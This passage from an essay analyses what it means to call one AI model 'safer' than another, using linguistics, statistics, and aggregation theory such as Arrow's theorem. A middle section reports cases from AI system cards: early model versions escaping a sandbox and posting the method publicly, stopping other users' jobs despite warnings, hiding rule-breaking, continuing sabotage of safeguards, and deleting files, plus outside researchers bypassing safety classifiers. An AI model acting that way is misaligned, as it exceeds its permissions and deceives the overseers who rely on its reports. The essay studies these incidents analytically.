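It can also fail in the other direction if the standard for "safe" changes between the two halves of the sentence. A chainsaw with a good chain brake is not unsafe for a chainsaw, and a teddy bear with loose button eyes is unsafe for a baby, but the chainsaw is not safer than the bear. Similarly, a research model could meet the standard for experts, and a homework helper could miss the standard for children, without the research model being safer.

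People easily confuse a comparison with a threshold, and children do so especially clearly. The psychologist Jean Piaget told children that Edith was fairer than Suzanne and darker than Lili, then asked which of the three had the darkest hair. The answer is Suzanne, but many children said Lili. Piaget thought they had reasoned that Edith and Suzanne were both fair and that Edith and Lili were both dark, so Lili must be the dark one.

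### What a comparison suggests about both things

Linguists call a sentence evaluative if it conveys that something passes the threshold for an adjective. "John is tall" is evaluative, but "John is taller than Sue" traditionally isn't considered so, because both might be short. With some comparisons, the implication depends on the adjective. Hénot-Mortier (2023), in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, gives the standard contrast: "John is as tall as Paul" leaves open whether either man is tall, but "John is as short as Paul" suggests that both are short. By analogy, "A is as dangerous as B" would suggest that both models are dangerous, while "A is as safe as B" would commit the speaker to much less.

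"More dangerous than" might carry a similar hint for another reason. If "dangerous" has a minimum standard, as "wet" and "dirty" do, then anything more dangerous than something else must itself be dangerous, if only slightly. *Evaluativity across adjective and construction types* (Brasoveanu and Rett, 2017) describes the standard theory, on which "This shirt is dirtier than these jeans" also implies that the jeans are dirty. That seems too strong, since a shirt with one spot is dirtier than spotless jeans. But the sentence plausibly hints that the jeans are dirty, because few people would compare the dirt on two garments if one had none.

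Brasoveanu and Rett tested what people infer. Participants read that a detective had told a police chief, for example, that Martha was stronger than Bertha, and that the chief had concluded that Martha was strong. They rated how justified the conclusion was, from −2 (not justified at all) to 2 (strongly justified). One experiment used adjectives whose threshold depends on context, such as "strong" and "heavy", and kept data from 42 students. Another used adjectives such as "full", "straight" and "perfect", and kept data from 48. Each student judged 64 of these inferences, mixed with 67 unrelated ones.

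Participants rated the chief's conclusion somewhat or strongly justified around 40 per cent of the time, although on the traditional view hardly anyone should accept it. They accepted the matching conclusion about the second person, that Bertha was strong, less than 20 per cent of the time. The comparison therefore seems to hint that the person named first meets the threshold for the adjective. It made no clear difference whether the adjective was the positive or the negative member of its pair, so the results give little support to the idea that "more dangerous than" hints at a threshold and "safer than" does not.

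A comparative may itself imply that the first thing named has the quality being compared. Or people who know only how Martha and Bertha rank may use Bertha as the standard, and so count Martha as strong because she is stronger than Bertha. To test which explanation was right, Brasoveanu and Rett ran a third experiment with 43 students, in which each report compared three people, as in "Maria is taller than Sophie, and Sophie is taller than Joe." If the comparative itself implied tallness, participants should have been about equally willing to accept "Maria is tall" and "Sophie is tall", since each woman is named first in one comparison. They were much more willing to accept that Maria was tall (p < 0.001). This favours the second explanation, because Sophie is in the middle and the order alone gives no reason to call her tall.

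None of the adjectives in the second experiment was "safe", and students judging invented police reports may read differently from software buyers. Still, the explanation applies naturally to a press release that compares a new model with only one older model. Some readers will take the old model as the standard and conclude that the new one is safe. The readers supply that threshold themselves, but the developer may benefit from it even without having written "safe". A table of a dozen models would give readers less reason to conclude that the middle-ranked models are safe, though the top model would probably keep its advantage.

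### "Not unsafe" and "safe"

The last restatement also contains the phrase "not unsafe", which means the same as "safe" only if no model can fall between safe and unsafe. Every whole number is either odd or even, but many people are neither tall nor short. If a model counts as safe below 1 per cent and as unsafe above 5 per cent, then A, at 3 per cent, is neither safe nor unsafe.

People often take "not tall" to mean "rather short", but seldom take "not short" to mean "rather tall". Ruytenbeek, Verheyen and Spector (2017), in *Asymmetric inference towards the antonym*, tested this by asking people how acceptable certain sentences were in one experiment and directly asking what they would infer in another. The first experiment, as Hénot-Mortier describes it, used English and French pairs such as "John is not tall. Paul is short too" and "John is not short. Paul is tall too." The word "too"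 makes sense only if the first sentence already implies the second adjective, so the more natural a pair sounds, the stronger the inference. Both experiments confirmed that people infer the opposite more readily when the positive adjective is negated, and that this difference is greater for pairs like "lucky" and "unlucky", where one word visibly contains the other, than for pairs like "tall" and "short".

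"Safe" and "unsafe" are a pair of that kind. If they follow the pattern, people will tend to hear "B is not safe" as "B is unsafe", but will hear "A is not unsafe" as something weaker than "A is safe". The linguist Manfred Krifka explains this difference by the effort each phrase takes. "Not safe" is about as complicated as "unsafe", so a listener has no reason to look for a difference in meaning. "Not unsafe" is much more complicated than "safe", so a listener will assume the speaker had a reason to avoid the shorter word. Politeness may also play a part, because people say "not good" to avoid saying "bad".

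"Not dangerous" is a different case, since "dangerous" does not contain "safe". Alexandropoulou and Gotzner, in *Negation, polarity and scale structure*, tested it in an experiment with eight sets of adjectives, one of which was "safe", "riskless", "dodgy" and "dangerous". Participants read statements by someone who knew the facts. In one example, a government examiner reviewing hospitals for hygiene called one hospital "pristine", another "not dirty" and a third "not filthy". Participants then gave each hospital the mark from 1 to 5 that they thought the examiner meant. The analysis covers 48 people, who each gave 64 marks.

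Without negation, people rated the four adjectives in a set differently, mostly giving 5 to words like "pristine", 4 to "clean", 2 to "dirty" and 1 to "filthy". Negation blurred these distinctions. "Not dirty" and "not filthy" both got mostly 3s and 4s, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.88). "Not clean" and "not pristine" both got low and middling marks, again with no significant difference (p = 0.42). But "not dirty" scored significantly differently from "clean" (p < 0.05), as did "not clean" from "dirty" (p < 0.01).

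This is surprising if a thing is clean whenever it has no dirt on it, because then there should be nothing in between. Alexandropoulou and Gotzner suggest that the task created a middle ground, since people rating eight similar statements side by side on a five-point scale will look for fine distinctions. They do not report separate figures for the "safe" set, which treats "safe" as a stronger word than "riskless", though many people would rank them the other way round. If that set follows the general pattern, a reader told that a model is "not dangerous" would place it somewhere between the middle of the scale and "safe".

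### Safety and how well the danger is known

So far, "less dangerous" has been a good equivalent of "safer", provided that both words describe the source of possible harm and use the same method to combine the respects in which it can be dangerous. Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson reject even this qualified equivalence in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006). Engineers often define safety as low risk, where risk depends on how likely and how severe a harm would be. The three philosophers argue that safety also depends on how well anyone knows that likelihood and severity. On their view, if two options have the same estimated risk, the one whose estimate rests on much better evidence is safer.

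Two hypothetical new models, C and D, both have an estimated failure rate of 1 per cent, and their failures are equally bad. C failed once in 100 test cases, and D failed 1,000 times in 100,000. A 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the results reasonably well, runs from 0.03 to 5.4 per cent for C, but only from 0.94 to 1.06 per cent for D. Most people choosing a model for a hospital would want D, and they might well call it safer, although nobody has shown that C is more dangerous.

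The obvious reply is that the two estimates were never really equal. A single failure in 100 cases is weak evidence, and a careful estimate should allow for that. One way of doing so is to start with an assumption about failure rates and let the test results revise it. If the starting assumption carries as much weight as $a$ failures in $m$ earlier cases, and the model then fails $k$ times in $n$ tests, the expected failure rate is

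$$\hat{r} = \frac{k + a}{n + m}$$

Someone who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely has $a = 1$ and $m = 2$. That gives a risk of 2/102, or about 2 per cent, for C, and 1,001/100,002, or about 1 per cent, for D. D now has both the lower risk and the better evidence, so "safer" and "less risky" apply to the same model again.

This works, but the result depends on the starting assumption:

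| Starting assumption | Expected rate for C | Expected rate for D | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 2 cases | 1.96% | 1.00% | D |
| 1 failure in 100 cases | 1.00% | 1.00% | tie |
| 1 failure in 1,000 cases | 0.18% | 0.99% | C |

A tester who expects new models to be very reliable will therefore rank the barely tested one first. That expectation may be well founded, for example on a long record with similar models. But it did not come from the 100 test cases, and it hardly affects the estimate for D, which was tested on 100,000.

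The middle row is the most useful for judging the objection, because the estimate already includes the uncertainty and the two models still tie. On that assumption, there is about a 9 per cent chance that C's true rate is above 2 per cent and about a 26 per cent chance that it is below 0.5 per cent, while there is practically no chance that D's is above 2 per cent. Someone who cares only about the expected number of failures has no reason to prefer either model, but a hospital that could cope with a rate of 1 per cent and not 2 per cent has a good reason to prefer D. Defenders of the risk-based definition can account for this too, by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, but then their measure of risk includes a decision about how cautious to be.

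Another reply is that evidence doesn't make anything safer. A bridge doesn't become stronger when an engineer inspects it. If the inspection goes well, it is natural to say that the bridge was safe all along and nobody knew, which would be a contradiction if being safe required being known to be safe. On this view, C may be as safe as D, or safer, and D's users only have better reason for confidence. This reply is convincing about a bridge that has already been inspected, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose between C and D today and uses "safer" to mean the option they have better grounds to trust.

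Both uses are common, and they require different evidence. If "safer" describes the models themselves, equal estimates don't show whether C or D is safer, and more tests of C could settle the question in favor of either. D is already safer if the word describes what a user can rely on now, but C could match or surpass it after another 99,900 tests, with no change to the model.

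## Whether a model, a product or a situation is what is safer

A tame tiger may attack less often than a bad-tempered cat scratches, so the tiger is safer if "safer" describes an animal's temper. The cat is safer if the word describes the harm to expect from keeping the animal at home, because a tiger's attack is much worse than a scratch. If the word describes the animal together with its enclosure, a tiger behind thick glass at a zoo is safer than a cat on somebody's lap.

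People use "safer" about AI in the same three ways. They may be describing a model's disposition, which is how it tends to behave in given circumstances. They may mean the expected harm from using it, which also depends on how much people use it, for what, and how bad its failures are. Or they may be describing a product, which consists of a model, the filters around it, the tools it can use and the people who may use it. A new release can be safer than the old one in one sense and less safe in another.

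### The best-aligned model with the greatest risk

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It had decided not to release the model generally, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected partners who maintain important software could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic called it the "best-aligned model" it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure. Two sentences later it wrote that the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

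There was good evidence for the first statement. In Anthropic's adversarial tests, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as those against its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half, and over-refusal did not increase. But when outside testers gave the models a made-up history of sabotaging their own safeguards, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

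Anthropic explained how both statements could be true by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to the most dangerous parts. The added danger can outweigh the guide's greater care.

Suppose the novice has an accident on 1 in 10,000 easy climbs and 1 in 100 hard ones, and the seasoned guide has half those rates, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200. If the novice leads only easy climbs and the seasoned guide only hard ones, the seasoned guide has accidents 50 times as often. But a client who has already chosen a climb is still safer with the seasoned guide.

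Anthropic gave three reasons why greater capability adds to the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misreads a request or acts on a bad motive. It also tends to solve problems in ways that an average user finds hard to follow, so casual checks catch less. And because it usually works well, people give it more access and watch it less closely. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview more widely than earlier models, and often with less supervision.

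The card describes several incidents, all involving early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked another early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all the similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use and saw none of the most severe kinds in the final version. It says even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6.

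### Whether the two statements conflict

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the same model, separates two things that must both happen before a model does harm of this kind. The model must attempt a harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. If we add how often people use the model and how bad the results are, we can write

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i n_i \, p_i \, s_i \, h_i$$

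where $i$ stands for a kind of task, $n_i$ is the number of such tasks the model does, $p_i$ is the chance that it attempts something harmful in one of them, $s_i$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and $h_i$ is the average harm when it does. "Best-aligned" is mainly a claim about $p$, while "greatest risk" is a claim about the whole sum. A model can have a lower $p$ for every kind of task and still have a higher total, because people give it riskier tasks or because its attempts succeed more often and do more damage. So the two statements don't conflict.

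The two claims would conflict if "aligned" also covered how bad a model's unwanted actions are. Even though they are consistent, either could be false. Anthropic admits that the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened are hard to imitate in its automated tests, so it knows least about $p$ for some of the tasks that matter most. The ranking by risk is also a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, not a calculation. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and had rated it "Very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6. Both ratings include "very low", so readers can tell that the risk has gone up only from the words "higher than for previous models".

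Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, call the mountaineering comparison faulty because a guide and a client have a relationship of personal trust, and the client can choose not to climb. They think AI is more like the engine of a passenger plane, with the public on board. This is a fair objection to what the comparison suggests about consent, since people whose data a model leaks may never have agreed to its use. But it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because a more reliable engine could also lead an airline to fly longer and more dangerous routes.

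Verma and Tkeshelashvili also argue that policymakers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release and continued monitoring. Their evidence is that Anthropic reviewed an early version for 24 hours before its staff began using it widely, and the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards. We would expect this if risk depends on how people use a model.

### When the rarer failure does more harm

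The same thing can happen with only one kind of task. Let models A and B now have different figures from before. A fails once in 1,000 tasks, at a cost of 10 each time, and B fails once in 5,000 tasks, at a cost of 200. The costs are in some agreed unit of harm, which assumes that people can weigh a deleted file against a leaked password. The expected harm per task is

$$\text{A: } \tfrac{1}{1000} \times 10 = 0.01 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \tfrac{1}{5000} \times 200 = 0.04$$

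B fails a fifth as often as A, but its expected harm per task is four times as high. B therefore looks safer when the models are ranked by failure rate, and A looks safer when they are ranked by expected harm.

The totals also depend on how much people use each model:

| Tasks done by A | Tasks done by B | Total harm from A | Total harm from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
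| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

If B does four times as much harm per task as A, it still does less harm in total when it does fewer than a quarter as many tasks. A customer choosing a model for a particular job should look at the harm per task, but an insurer or a regulator has reason to look at the total. A developer can reduce B's total harm by letting fewer people use it, without changing the model.

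Which model is safer also depends on supervision. If a human reviewer catches four out of five of B's failures before they do any damage, B's expected harm falls to 0.008 per task, which is less than A's. If the reviewer checks A just as well, A's expected harm falls to 0.002, and A is again the safer of the two. By Anthropic's reasoning, people watch a model less closely when it seldom fails, so they would usually supervise B less closely than A.

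### Later system cards

Anthropic made a similar pair of statements about Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less capable model released on 30 June 2026. According to the system card's summary, Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but its alignment risk, though very low, is "higher than for previous Sonnet models".

This supports the pattern less than it seems to. The card's section on alignment risk instead concludes that the overall risk from Anthropic's models is higher than it was before Mythos Preview, and that Sonnet 5 does not add significantly to it. It does not explain why Sonnet 5 would be riskier than Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability would be the obvious explanation, but in a test of reproducing known software flaws, Sonnet 5 succeeded 52.7 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 65.2 per cent.

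Anthropic still uses capability and alignment together to judge risk. In the card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had judged very low, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties. Evidence of good behaviour alone would not have been enough for this argument.

### One model, two products

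Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they detect such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anyone can use Fable 5, but only approved organisations can use Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards.

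Anthropic reports that, in a test of attacking known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off reached 78 per cent of the available milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40 per cent. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so Anthropic treats Fable 5's hacking ability as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. In terms of how much it could help a hacker, the model inside Fable 5 is more dangerous than Opus 4.8, but the product with its safeguards is not.

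Tests of willingness to help with misuse also gave different rankings. Without the extra safeguards, Mythos 5 was about as easy to misuse as Opus 4.8. In a smaller set of about 440 tests per product, with each model behind its usual filters, Fable 5 was harder to misuse than Opus 4.8. More than half of the Fable conversations involved a switch to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score measures a combination of two models and filters rather than either model alone.

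The safeguards do not help with every danger. In coding sessions chosen to provoke destructive behaviour, such as deleting files without permission, Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Opus 4.8 and its destructive actions affected more, although Anthropic flagged only 1 to 2 per cent of sessions. Fable 5's new classifiers screen for dangerous subjects and attempts at copying, not for carelessness, and more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions never involve a switch. A customer who worries about losing a database can therefore expect Fable 5 to behave much like Mythos 5. Fable 5 is probably less safe than Opus 4.8 for that customer's files, even though it is harder for a criminal to misuse.

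Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so it is more dangerous if the same person uses both. But a small number of approved defenders use Mythos 5, while the users of Fable 5 include anybody who wants to try to get past its filters. It is an open question which of the two does more harm in total.

A product can also change when its model does not. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both products, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic added that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could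 find the same flaws. If so, the bypass gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere, so the expected harm was small, whatever the bypass showed about the safeguards.

### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

Two years before these releases, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about safety by looking at a model alone. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and it has four premises:

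1. Whether a response does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening something harmful, may be worded like any other email about a deadline. The harmful part is the attachment or the linked page.
2. The model usually has no access to that information. The person who asks for the email doesn't have to show the model the attachment.
3. A model that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones can only refuse both or answer both.
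4. Refusing both would cost too much. A model that never helped with phishing would have to stop writing emails, including ordinary marketing.

They conclude that a question about safety makes sense only in a specified context, and that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners, for example, can examine the attachment.

Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are about general biology, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Fable 5 is close to an example of this. Anthropic was not confident that it could block only the dangerous requests, so it had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry questions instead. It also planned to give approved researchers a version without those safeguards. Approval depends on who is asking, which the request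 alone doesn't show.

But the same case shows that the model matters. Anthropic added the broad filters because of what this model could do, and it let Opus 4.8 answer the same questions. If safety depended only on context, Anthropic would have had no reason to switch models.

The premises are plausible for emails, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one in the essay's title. They imply that a developer cannot rule out misuse by changing only the model, but one model could still be safer than another. Sugar is soluble even if it stays dry and never dissolves. Solubility is a disposition, a property that a thing has all the time but shows only in certain circumstances. Similarly, a model has a tendency to respond in certain ways to certain prompts, whether or not anyone sends them. If A refuses to write an email for someone who admits to planning a fraud, and B writes it, that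 is a real difference between the models, even though a more careful criminal could fool both.

This reply works only in some cases. "Soluble" normally means soluble in water, but "safe" has no agreed default situation. We can still call A safer without naming a situation if it behaves at least as well as B in every situation that matters, and better in some. But if A is better at refusing to help criminals and B is better at not deleting files, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that somebody has to specify the situation first.

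Some dispositions also depend on things outside the object. A key can lose its power to open a door because someone changes the lock. Similarly, a model that can exploit a flaw in a popular browser becomes less dangerous when users install a version without the flaw, even though the model has not changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents. The incidents with Mythos Preview suggest why. The version that stopped everyone's evaluation jobs had received specific warnings to be careful, so it did not lack information about the context.

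In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to work on the model and sometimes on the system around it, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. This is sensible advice about where to put safety measures, but it doesn't settle whether "safer" describes a model, a product or a situation. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that developers should improve models and still hold that safety is a property of the model and its surroundings together, just as a mechanic can make a drive safer by changing only the brakes.

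A later essay, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, defends the stronger view that safety comes from the system engineers build around an AI. Its example is a program that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however intelligent the AI inside it is.

That is convincing for a program with two possible answers, but less so for an AI agent that can run code, because how well a restriction works may depend on the model it is meant to restrict. The sealed-off computer in Anthropic's test was meant to reach only a few approved services, but an early version of Mythos Preview found a way from there to the wider internet. The same restrictions would probably have been enough to contain a weaker model.

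## Combining several harms into one ranking

Suppose that model A gives dangerous help on 1 per cent of requests about weapons and responds badly in 20 per cent of conversations about self-harm. For model B, the rates are 3 per cent and 8 per cent. A is safer on weapons and B on self-harm, so somebody has to combine the two results to say which model is safer overall.

An adjective is multidimensional if its application depends on several respects. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's *Multidimensional Adjectives* starts with the example of "healthy". Suzy may have a stronger heart than Bill but worse joints, so whether she is healthier depends on how the two respects combine. "Safe" also fits the definition, though it is not one of the paper's examples.

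On their account, "Suzy is healthier than Bill" is true or false only relative to an aggregation rule, which combines the rankings or scores for each aspect of health into one overall ranking. The context may exclude some rules, but it often leaves several. When it does, "healthier" is vague as well as "healthy".

We can adapt their argument for this to AI. Imagine a series of models that all fail on 1 per cent of weapons requests, as A does, while their failure rate on self-harm falls in tiny steps from 99 per cent to 8 per cent. The first model is presumably less safe than B, and the last is safer than B because it is equal on self-harm and better on weapons. Yet no single step looks like the one at which the models become safer than B. "Taller" doesn't have this problem, because any difference in height makes one person taller than the other.

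### How much a weapons failure counts

The simplest aggregation rule is a weighted average. Let $w$ be the weight on weapons, between 0 and 1, and give the rest to self-harm. The danger scores are then

$$\text{A: } 1w + 20(1-w) = 20 - 19w \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 3w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 5w$$

A has the lower score when $20 - 19w < 8 - 5w$, which means $w > 6/7$, or about 0.86.

| Weight on weapons | A's danger score | B's danger score | Safer |
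|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | B |
| 6/7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | tie |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 3.25 | A |

At a weight of 6/7, one weapons failure counts as much as six self-harm failures. The two models tie at this weight because switching from B to A prevents 2 failures in every 100 weapons requests but adds 12 in every 100 self-harm conversations.

The weight depends partly on facts. If people hold 1,000 conversations about self-harm for every request about weapons, A does less harm in total only if the average weapons failure is more than 6,000 times as harmful as the average self-harm failure. A developer can count the conversations. The weight also depends on how often a bad answer leads to an injury or a death, but hardly anyone has good data on that.

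The buyer's situation can also determine which model is safer. A counselling service that never receives weapons requests should give them almost no weight, which makes B the safer model for that service.

Even if we knew how many people each kind of failure kills, injures or distresses, we would still have to compare a small chance of many deaths with a steady number of individual tragedies, and decide whether harm to the person typing counts the same as harm to a stranger. If there are moral facts, they might settle this, but no test of the models would reveal them. Facts about how English speakers use "safer" are unlikely to settle it. D'Ambrosio and Hedden say that a theory of aggregation may describe how speakers combine the respects in a comparison, prescribe how they should, or do some of both. Speakers would probably reject a weight of zero on weapons, but it's hard to believe that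 their usage supports a weight of 0.87 over 0.85.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the tester combines the two failure rates. Averaging them makes B safer, with a score of 5.5 to A's 10.5. Multiplying them makes A safer, because A's product is 1 × 20 = 20 and B's is 3 × 8 = 24. One advantage of multiplying is that the ranking stays the same if someone rescales all the weapons figures. But it would also give a perfect score to a model that never failed on weapons, however badly that model treated people in distress.

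### Counting harms instead of weighing them

A tester who doesn't want to choose weights might call one model safer than another if it does better on most harms. Take three new models, A, B and C, and three harms:

| Harm | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | A | B | C |
| Bad advice about self-harm | B | C | A |
| Deleting files | C | A | B |

Suppose one model counts as safer than another if it does better on most of three harms: weapons, files and self-harm. A beats B on weapons and files, so A is safer than B. B beats C on weapons and self-harm, so B is safer than C. But C beats A on self-harm and files, so C is safer than A, and the comparisons form a cycle. A company could release C, replace it with B, then A, then C again, and truthfully announce each time that the new model was safer than the last on most harms.

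The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785, for voters choosing among candidates. Majority rule also gives every harm the same weight, however serious it is. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that elections give voters an equal say out of fairness, but fairness isn't owed to the dimensions of an adjective such as "safe". A tester therefore has no reason to count rudeness as heavily as help with making nerve gas.

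### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. His subject was how to combine people's preferences, but the mathematics is the same with harms in place of voters and models in place of candidates. He assumed that the rule uses only the order of the models on each harm, and not the size of the gaps between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form. In plain words, they are:

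1. The rule works whatever the order of the models on each harm turns out to be.
2. The result is always a full ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties and never with a cycle.
3. A model that does better than another on every harm ranks above it overall.
4. No single harm decides everything. There is no harm such that whichever model does better on it always ranks higher overall.
5. The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each harm, and not on any third model.

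Arrow proved that if there are at least three models to rank, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Arrow showed that no rule can satisfy the other conditions for every possible set of results. It may still be possible to rank three particular models. If A beats B on every harm and B beats C on every harm, the order is obvious. Although the models have only one actual set of results, the rule needs to handle others because testers who want to be trusted choose it before they see the results. Arrow gave much the same reason for his first condition.

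If all the conditions applied to "safer", we could say that one model was safer than another in some respect but never that it was safer overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most multidimensional adjectives, since people use them without trouble. Their ease is some evidence that overall comparisons are possible, though people can use a word fluently for a long time before they meet a case where it stops making sense. To allow overall comparisons, we have to give up at least one condition.

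One option is to drop completeness, the part of the second condition that requires the rule to rank every pair. A tester could then call A safer than B only if A is at least as good on every harm and better on at least one, and leave all other pairs unranked. Majority rule satisfies completeness but not transitivity, the requirement that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C.

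A weighted average satisfies all five numbered conditions, as long as at least two harms have some weight. It gives up Arrow's background assumption, because it compares the size of A's lead on weapons with the size of B's lead on self-harm. The encyclopedia entry reports a result by the economist Amartya Sen that the impossibility remains even with exact measurements of each harm, unless sizes can also be compared across harms. In the weighting example, 6/7 is useful only to someone who can say how many self-harm failures are as bad as one weapons failure.

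Other ways around the problem have worse drawbacks. A rule that ranks models by their failure rate on weapons, and uses self-harm only to break ties, violates the fourth condition. It would rank a model that fails 1 per cent of the time on weapons and 90 per cent on self-harm above one that fails 1.1 per cent of the time on weapons and never on self-harm.

Ranking models by adding up points for their place on each harm violates the fifth condition. Suppose there are four models, and the safest on each harm gets 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1. On one harm the order is A, B, C, D, and on two others it is B, A, C, D. B leads A by 11 points to 10. If C and D then improve enough to overtake B on the first harm, but not A, B drops to 9 points and A stays at 10, so A now ranks as safer than B although neither has changed.

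Ranking models by letter grades also requires comparing how bad different harms are, though the comparison is less visible. With an odd number of harms, a tester can grade each model on each harm and rank the models by their middle grade. This uses no numbers and meets versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades, but it assumes that a "poor" for weapons is as bad as a "poor" for self-harm. If the standards behind the grades can differ greatly from one harm to another, the grades carry no more information than plain rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies.

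### Harms on different kinds of scale

So far we have measured both harms by failure rates, but testers measure different harms in different ways. An ordinal scale, for example, gives only an order. If experts rank three models by how badly they might mislead a patient, the ranking doesn't show how large the gap is between first and second.

On an interval scale, the gaps between values can also be compared. The difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as the difference between 20°C and 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. Chess ratings are similar, and a tester could rate models the same way, using the results of contests between attackers and defenders. A ratio scale also has a meaningful zero, so if one model costs twice as much to attack as another in dollars, it also costs twice as much in euros.

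Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, ask how anyone can combine such different scales. Adding the numbers doesn't work, because the choice of unit can then change which model ranks as safer, and it shouldn't. Suppose an attack on A costs $10,000 and A has a defence rating of 50, while an attack on B costs $20,000 and B has a rating of 45. If we write the costs in thousands of dollars, A scores 10 + 50 = 60 and B scores 20 + 45 = 65, so B ranks as safer. If we write them in tens of thousands, A scores 1 + 50 = 51 and B scores 2 + 45 = 47, so A ranks as safer.

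Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that a seemingly natural requirement, that the ranking never change when somebody rescales the numbers, can make some respects irrelevant. Her result applies when the respects fall into at least two groups with separate scales, and nobody can compare sizes between the groups. It also assumes that the rule satisfies conditions like Arrow's and that tiny changes in the scores don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking. One group of respects then determines the whole ranking, and the others don't count even as tie-breakers. Applied to "safer", this would mean that either the cost of an attack or the defence rating had no effect on which model ranked as safer.

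Hedden and Nebel reply that the requirement about rescaling conflates two different events. If the cost figures change from 10 and 20 to 1 and 2, the unit may have changed from thousands of dollars to tens of thousands, or both models may have become ten times cheaper to attack. The ranking should stay the same in the first case, but there is no reason it must in the second. Both cases produce the same bare numbers, so Hedden and Nebel replace the numbers with quantities that include their units, such as 5 kilograms in place of 5.

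Suppose that $1,000 of attack cost is worth one rating point. B costs $10,000 more to attack, which is worth 10 points, and A's rating is 5 points better, so B is safer. Converting the dollar amounts to another currency doesn't change this result. If both models become ten times cheaper to attack, B's advantage shrinks to $1,000, or one point, and A becomes safer because the attack costs themselves have changed.

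Percentages may avoid the difficulty. They have no arbitrary unit, and Hedden and Nebel note that Khmelnitskaya's theorem doesn't cover such scales.

Their answer shows that one can rank models on such mixed evidence without contradiction. It doesn't show that $1,000 is worth one rating point, and they don't claim it could. They deliberately allow a very wide range of rules, to be narrowed down separately for each concept.

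### When no weighting is needed

Some pairs of models are easy to rank. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every harm and better on at least one. For example, a new model that failed on 2 per cent of weapons requests and 7 per cent of self-harm conversations would dominate B, which fails on 3 and 8 per cent. The dominant model has the lower danger score whatever the weights are, provided that each harm has a positive weight.

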